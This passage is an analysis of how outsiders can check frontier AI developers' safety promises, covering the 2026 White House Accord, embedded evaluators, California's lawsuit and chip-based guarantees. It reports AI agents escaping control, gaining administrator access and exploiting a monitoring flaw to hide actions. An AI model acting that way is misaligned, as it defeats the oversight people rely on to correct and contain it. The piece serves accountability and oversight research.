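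A request for permission to slow down is a weak commitment, because the company doesn't have to slow down if officials refuse. Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators was stronger because it didn't depend on anyone else. Altman matched that promise, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

Trump dismissed the concerns on September 14. According to Thomas, he said that the United States already had guardrails and that China would benefit from doubts about American AI. The next day Zuckerberg argued that competition and liability already gave each company enough reason to be careful. By mid-September, the two developers closest to the frontier were asking for binding rules, but Meta wanted each company to act alone and Trump saw no need for new rules.

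### What the Accord contains

On September 29, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the accord has four layers. Each company sets up internal controls covering what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator checks them again, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure any problems are fixed.

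| Request | Who made it | What the Accord provides |
|---|---|---|
| A binding law | Amodei and OpenAI | No legal duty, but a remark that one "may make sense" later |
| Rules for unwilling developers | Amodei and OpenAI | Nothing for companies that didn't sign |
| Independent assessment | Amodei and OpenAI | An external auditor or evaluator |
| Employee-like access for evaluators | Amodei, with Altman's agreement | No minimum level of access |
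| Common safety standards | Amodei and OpenAI | Regular meetings to develop them |
| Reporting of incidents | OpenAI | Reports to the company's own board |
| Limits on the pace of development | Amodei | None |
| Antitrust permission | Amodei | None |
| International standards | Amodei and OpenAI | None |

The external auditor is the Accord's one large concession to the developers' requests, but it is incomplete. The National Law Review notes that the text sets no qualifications or independence standards for auditors and doesn't specify how they should test or require anyone to publish their findings. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it names no agency to supervise compliance and sets no penalty for failing to comply.

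The outcome is closest to what Zuckerberg wanted. He had argued that each lab should take its own precautions, and the Accord makes "every company" responsible for its own technology, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Zuckerberg welcomed it as "a significant positive step". He may have influenced the terms, but Trump would probably have favoured similar ones anyway.

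Amodei and OpenAI may still have helped to bring the agreement about. Trump dismissed the need for new safeguards in the middle of the month, then signed a list of them at the end. But the meeting was also meant to address public fears about AI, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, and people in communities across the country opposed data centres. The executives' warnings, the break-ins and the approaching congressional elections all added to the pressure for an agreement, so the timing can't show which of them mattered most.

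The Accord had no deadlines. On December 3 administration officials met the companies and agreed on some, which CNA (2026) reports.

| Date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal team and hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce how they will set up the internal controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
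| January 31, 2027 | "Aim to" have the board committee meet and review compliance |

These dates make the Accord easier to check, though outsiders will know whether a company has hired an auditor by December 31 only if someone names the auditor. As with the Seoul deadline, most signatories will probably do something by the date, but it may achieve little because the companies will write the minimum standards themselves. The promise about the board committee is even weaker, because a company only has to aim for a meeting and can miss the date without breaking the promise.

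### Why sign something weaker?

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the Accord, a voluntary commitment, just after saying that such commitments weren't enough. The other companies' decisions to sign are easier to explain. Zuckerberg had argued against coordinated limits, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, thought that regulation would hurt American companies in competition with China. For these companies, the Accord may have been an easy way to make a law less likely, as in Segerson and Miceli's model.

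Anthropic and OpenAI may have signed the Accord because no binding rule was on offer. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer values a safety law at 100 and thinks it has a 20% chance of passing, for an expected value of 20. The Accord is worth 10 to the developer because competitors will adopt some controls. If the Accord cuts the chance of a law to 15%, the expected value rises to 10 + 15 = 25, so the developer should sign. If the Accord cuts the chance to 5%, the expected value falls to 15, and the developer should try to stop the agreement. But if the other companies will sign anyway, one developer's refusal will hardly affect the chance of a law and will mainly annoy the president.

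Amodei's later conduct fits this explanation. At the signing he said that "how we address those risks is still under discussion". On November 30 he published a second essay with five principles for legislation, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* summarises. Developers would have to assess risks before training an advanced model or using it internally. Independent testers would examine the model, and the government could block it if it was unsafe. Evaluators would work inside the companies. A developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor, and would have to meet safety thresholds before going further.

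He also wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. If the delay happened as described, Anthropic made a sacrifice that publishing an essay doesn't require. A company that saw the Accord as a substitute for a law would have had little reason to publish any of this two months after signing.

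A less flattering explanation is that calling for binding rules carried little risk. A developer that expects the president to refuse a strict law can gain a reputation for responsibility by asking for one. Private lobbying is a better guide to what developers want, and some of Anthropic's became public in the autumn, when a federal bill it had drafted for a few congressional offices leaked. The bill would have let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a dangerous model if an independent evaluator's assessment supported the request. It would also have overridden some state laws.

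The draft is evidence that Anthropic wanted some law, since the company was asking for binding rules in private too. But it was weaker than Anthropic's public position. In June the company had proposed that an agency should be able to block models, and The Decoder's account of the proposal doesn't mention having to persuade a court first. Zvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, argues that the federal standard wasn't strong enough to justify overriding state laws. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft didn't include everything the company wanted and that it would clarify the states' role. In his November essay Amodei wrote that federal law should be mostly a minimum that states could exceed. The criticism may have changed Anthropic's position, or the company may have meant this all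 along and drafted it badly.

Fear of the president could also explain the signatures. Four days before the ceremony, the D.C. Circuit had upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, so the company had recent experience of how refusing this administration could hurt it. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would not have welcomed another dispute. This explanation is plausible, but the only evidence for it is the timing. Nobody has reported that the administration threatened a company that hesitated to sign.

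Finally, the Accord brought in companies that had held back. Meta hadn't agreed to government reviews in June, but three months later it promised to let an outside auditor examine its controls. A developer that worries about losing customers to less careful rivals has a reason to want those rivals to sign even a weak document, though it would gain much more if someone could penalise them for ignoring the document.

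For Anthropic, the first explanation fits the evidence best, though fear of the president may have contributed. In 2024, the company asked California to drop a proposed new agency and limit what the state could do before any harm occurred, but it now wants the federal government to be able to block models in advance. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* gives the speed of AI progress as the reason for urgency, and The Decoder reports that he no longer thinks transparency rules are enough. A large company with its own evaluators can also afford to comply with such a law more easily than Anthropic could have in 2024.

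OpenAI's motives are harder to judge. It supported state bills it had once opposed, including two that became law, so it has accepted some binding rules. But it did so after its own agents had caused the worst incident of the year, when opposing the bills would have been embarrassing. If Congress adjourns without passing a law, OpenAI's promise to keep supporting state legislation will apply in 2027, and legislators can then see whether it backs bills that would cost it money.

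## Who can check a frontier developer's promises today?

Anyone will be able to see whether OpenAI supports state bills in 2027, but most safety promises concern what happens inside a company, which outsiders can check only if the company invites them or the law gives them access. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began inviting outsiders to look, on very different terms, and California went to court over OpenAI's safety practices.

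### What evidence exists?

The table lists five common promises, starting with the easiest to check.

| Promise | Evidence that would settle it | Who sees that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a document | The document and its earlier versions | Everyone |
| Test a model before release | Test records, and proof that the tested model is the one on sale | The developer, invited evaluators, some government institutes |
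| Run training safely | Training logs, monitoring records, incident reports | The developer and, for parts of the work, embedded evaluators |
| Protect model weights | Results of attempted break-ins, records of who had access | The developer and any security firm it hires |
| Pause in future | None until the time comes | Nobody |

A reporter can check some promises using only public documents. In May 2025 Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* compared versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and found that the company had removed a 2023 promise to define its fourth safety level by the time it reached the third. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections without the detailed definition it had promised. The company replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the current one did set capability thresholds for the fourth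 level. It had posted a marked-up copy of the policy that discussed the change, but its main version history didn't mention it.

It is harder to tell whether a published document is candid. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It showed a private version of the same report to METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was defensible, but it was more reassuring than the private one, and only someone who had both could know that.

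Grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) depend partly on how much companies disclose, as do the scores for the White House pledges. Anthropic came first partly because of its "relatively strong transparency".

Outsiders can check a promise to test a model by testing the model themselves. In June 2026 OpenAI gave METR access to the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and to a "railfree" version. But OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR (2026) published about the evaluation. Readers therefore know that an outside test took place but can't rule out that OpenAI had an awkward result left out.

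Government institutes also test models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI's experts first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but when they combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, the attack succeeded about half the time. This is good evidence that outsiders find flaws a company has missed, though OpenAI chose which collaboration to describe.

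The security of model weights is harder to check than testing or training, because outsiders can't tell an undetected theft from no theft. The best evidence would come from a security firm that tried to break in and reported the result to someone other than the developer. None of the outside assessments OpenAI announced in November has this purpose. The public learns about weak security mostly from failures. For example, California alleges that OpenAI's own agents gained administrator-level access to critical internal systems, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

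Outsiders with enough access can check whether the condition for a pause has been met and whether a company that announced a pause is actually pausing, but nobody can verify today that a company will pause next year.

### Six evaluators at Anthropic

Outside access has grown quickly. For a 2025 review, Anthropic gave METR some internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees (METR, 2025). In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR examine their most capable internal models, as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes. On October 15 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access to internal systems. It said their access was roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams.

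NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* sets out the three tiers that Anthropic is developing.

| Tier | What the evaluators see | What they can publish | Members named so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | What they need for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| Second | More information | Their findings without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute publicly | None |
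| Third | Roughly what an employee sees | Much the same as the second tier | METR |

Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague working on the same risks, but it withholds customer data, legally privileged material and its models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies. For the same reason, METR keeps the team's work from its researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

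Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or practices. It can remove passages only if they fall into narrow categories that the two agreed on beforehand. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed, so readers who can't see the missing evidence can still learn that METR thought it mattered.

In the week of the announcement, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, though a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open.

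### What METR has found

METR published two reports on Anthropic on November 5, after about eleven weeks of studying internal data and interviewing employees. Anthropic appeared to be improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, benchmark scores had been rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also reported uncertainty and some disagreement within its team.

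The second report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), bears more directly on Anthropic's promises. METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that, by her reading of the November findings and Anthropic's policy, the company had crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Before they had such access, outsiders had little evidence to dispute a developer's judgement of its own thresholds.

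In September, Amodei proposed that developers slow down together, so the acceleration doesn't show that he broke a promise. If Anthropic later commits to a slower pace, METR's measurements could give outsiders a baseline for judging whether it keeps that commitment.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so the public saw only part of METR's case. The report also lists what METR could and couldn't discuss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the removals made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing what drives the acceleration would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).

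McCandlish's argument is reasonable for this subject, because evidence about why research is speeding up is close to being instructions for speeding it up. The argument would be a much weaker reason to hide whether a safeguard was switched on.

McCandlish also said that the study began before the embedded evaluator programme and was separate from it. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the November reports, whereas the October terms let it remove only narrow categories of information. So the reports don't show how the October terms will work when the embedded team finds something embarrassing.

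### OpenAI's narrower version

Altman matched Anthropic's pledge in September, promising evaluators "employee-like access". On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with four research organisations. Zvi sets out the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
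| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success | One run, and a narrower study than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of some of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, and no publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

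The assessors will see some of what OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That is more access than outside testers usually get. But none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and the company restricts which employees they can talk to.

Apollo's terms show how such a restriction could work. Suppose an employee tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

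Zvi points out that none of the four assessments will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. For a regulator deciding whether to believe OpenAI's promises, this is the most serious omission.

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI responds that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It adds that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance. This is a fair defence of a pilot programme, but it does little to rebut the charge that OpenAI fell short of its pledge, because Altman didn't make the pledge conditional on common standards and Anthropic had arranged broader access a month earlier. OpenAI has probably met the Accord, which sets no minimum level of access.

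An earlier pilot at OpenAI shows that even brief access can uncover flaws. From July 21 to August 11, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to study the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. They found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions, and a possible way for agents to escape security limits and use their users' full permissions. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws in its production safeguards, but the researchers hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary in which the researchers couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.

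### Staffing, dependence and revocable access

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks the comparison counts against the company. He says large banks get teams of examiners with decades of established procedure, while "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and would spend most of their time trying to keep up with the documents.

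The investigation of the Hugging Face attack supports his concern. Three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

A team of six could check whether Anthropic kept a specific promise, such as running a certain test on a particular model, but it couldn't certify that the company is safe. The team may also deter misconduct in areas it never examines, provided the company can't predict where the team will look. Unpredictable checks work better against repeated breaches than against a single one, for the reasons Stigler gave about infrequent crimes.

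The evaluators' independence is a separate problem. METR relies on donations and takes no payment from developers for its work, but it accepts free access to their models and computing credits, which it also uses for its own research (Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). David Sacks and other critics say METR isn't really independent of Anthropic because both have close ties to the same AI safety movement. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't depend on it financially, yet it pays Accenture directly for the first phase of Accenture's work. Anthropic thinks the government or a dedicated fund should eventually pay.

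METR's record is its best evidence that it can check a developer's promises. In May 2026, METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report and found that the report didn't adequately support its own conclusion, criticising the small sample in a staff survey, among other things (METR, 2026). Anthropic gave METR more access five months later. This shows that METR will publish criticism and that Anthropic will tolerate some, but neither has yet faced a finding that could stop a profitable release.

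Developers can also decline to renew access. This would be conspicuous for Anthropic, which has announced the arrangement and invited other companies to copy it. OpenAI could reduce access more quietly by not arranging another assessment, since at least two of its assessments last only weeks or months. A regulator who wants embedded evaluation to work as a commitment should therefore ask for long terms and a public explanation if access ends early.

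### When the law backs the promise

California's SB 53 makes the promises in a large developer's safety framework legally binding. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

But under SB 53 the developer still writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, the month after these duties took effect. The law can therefore penalise a developer for ignoring its current framework, but it doesn't stop the developer from replacing a strict promise with a weaker one before the strict one becomes burdensome.

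The attorney general also needs to find out about a breach. SB 53 protects employees who work on the most serious risks if they report danger or violations to him, to federal authorities or to certain colleagues, and it requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel. But it doesn't include outside evaluators among the people employees can safely report to. This gap matters because OpenAI fired three safety researchers who were closely involved with METR's work on the Hugging Face attack. Zvi says the stated reason was inappropriate sharing of information during an outside collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

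Audits reduce the need for insiders to come forward. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. A developer can't let a statutory audit lapse, as it could with a voluntary engagement, but the audit's value will depend on who chooses the auditor and what the auditor can see.

States can also use older laws. On November 16, the day OpenAI announced its assessors, California sued the company under the state's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance. Rob Bonta, the attorney general, calls OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). His office says OpenAI assured the public it ran its experiments under strict controls and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped.

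OpenAI responded that California was singling it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified. The company also said it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The case also shows that a state with the legal power to ask questions may not get full answers. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents at least 80 times during testing. But according to the complaint, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the company answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If the case goes forward, the state can ask a judge to order OpenAI to hand over more. Bonta's office had prepared for such work a year earlier, when he announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" (Jenner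 & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025)).

The Federal Trade Commission has a similar power nationally. Under its long-standing policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices. If a company advertised tests it never ran, that claim could be deceptive. A promise would be harder to call deceptive if the company made it sincerely and withdrew it openly, or if customers ignored it.

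The Federal Trade Commission usually can't fine a company the first time it deceives consumers, but it can impose an order and fine the company for violating it. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 over broken privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion, roughly a month's revenue, for violating the order.

In September 2026 an official confirmed to Reuters that the commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI laboratories. The commission can demand internal documents during an investigation, so it may see evidence that neither customers nor embedded evaluators have seen.

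Most other penalties are small for companies of this size. Reuters reported in August, citing a source, that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year. The table shows how long a developer would take to earn each amount at that rate.

| Law | Highest penalty | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| California's Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation | About a second |
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes |
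| New York's RAISE Act | $3 million for a repeat violation | 24 minutes |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover, here about $2 billion | 11 days |

If a new model would raise this developer's revenue by 1%, each day of delay would cost it $1.8 million. A single SB 53 penalty therefore wouldn't deter it from skipping a day of promised tests, even if it were certain to be caught.

The unfair competition penalties depend on how a court counts violations. They would come to $200,000 for each defendant if it counted each of OpenAI's 80 reported incidents once, or $2.5 billion if it counted a million misled customers. California also wants the court to order changes to how OpenAI works and the surrender of any profits from unlawful conduct. Those remedies and the publicity of a trial probably worry developers more than the standard fines do.

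### Commitments built into chips

Researchers proposed ways to make developers' claims checkable well before there were laws to enforce them. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, which Brundage, Avin and colleagues published in 2020, recommended ten mechanisms. The institutional mechanisms included outside audits, organised attempts to find a system's faults, rewards for people who report flaws, and sharing information about incidents. The software mechanisms included records that let an auditor trace how a company built a system. The hardware mechanisms included secure chips and precise measurement of how much computing power a project uses.

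Developers and legislators have since adopted versions of several institutional ideas. The hardware ideas have advanced more slowly, but they could help check the promise that is hardest to verify, a future pause. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose adding a second processor to AI chips. This *guarantee processor* would check whether the chip's use follows agreed rules. A tamper-resistant enclosure would protect both the chip and the guarantee processor.

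Suppose a developer promises not to train a model beyond a set amount of computation until the model passes an outside test. The guarantee processors would count the operations in the training run and stop it at the limit unless they received a digitally signed certificate from the tester. They could also produce signed statements that the developer had kept to the rule, so an official could check compliance without seeing the model's weights or training data.

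If a developer couldn't change the rule without the regulator's consent, it might still want to continue when the time came, but it couldn't do so alone. Its position would be close to that of Schelling's buyer, who made himself unable to pay more for the house. This arrangement would also make a conditional pause easier to offer, because rivals could check each other's compliance before relaxing their own.

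The design does not yet warrant that much trust. A companion report by Petrie and Aarne suggested that such systems could be in use by 2027, but this was an estimate of what was technically possible. Some of the components exist. For example, Nvidia sells chips that can prove cryptographically which software they are running.

Such proofs are hard to protect from the chip's owner, who can take the machine apart. In October 2025 a team that included researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University described an attack called TEE.fail. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they read traffic between a processor and its memory, extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD systems, and used them to undermine the proofs of Nvidia's chips. A developer that stood to gain billions of dollars by breaking its promise could afford a much more sophisticated attack.

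Guarantees also cover only the chips that have them. Developers already own large numbers of ordinary chips and could move a forbidden training run to them, so officials would need a reliable inventory of chips as well. A processor can enforce a rule only if it can be expressed as a calculation. It can count operations or check a signature, but it can't evaluate the quality of the outside test.

### Relying on a promise without trusting the developer

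Outsiders can now check some promises without trusting the developer. Anyone can confirm that the developer published a framework by the promised date and compare the wording with earlier versions. If an outside organisation says it tested a named model, an official can rely on its account of the tests after checking whether the developer had to approve the publication.

For training and internal safeguards, an official can sometimes trust METR instead of the developer. This is an improvement, but for now it applies mainly to Anthropic and to a small part of OpenAI's work. The official should rely more on METR's specific findings than on the absence of reported problems, since METR can't examine everything and the company may remove some of what METR finds.

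A regulator still has to take a developer's word that its weights are secure, unless she can commission her own tests. A promise to pause remains the least reliable of the five promises, because no outsider can check it in advance and no current law would stop the developer from withdrawing it.
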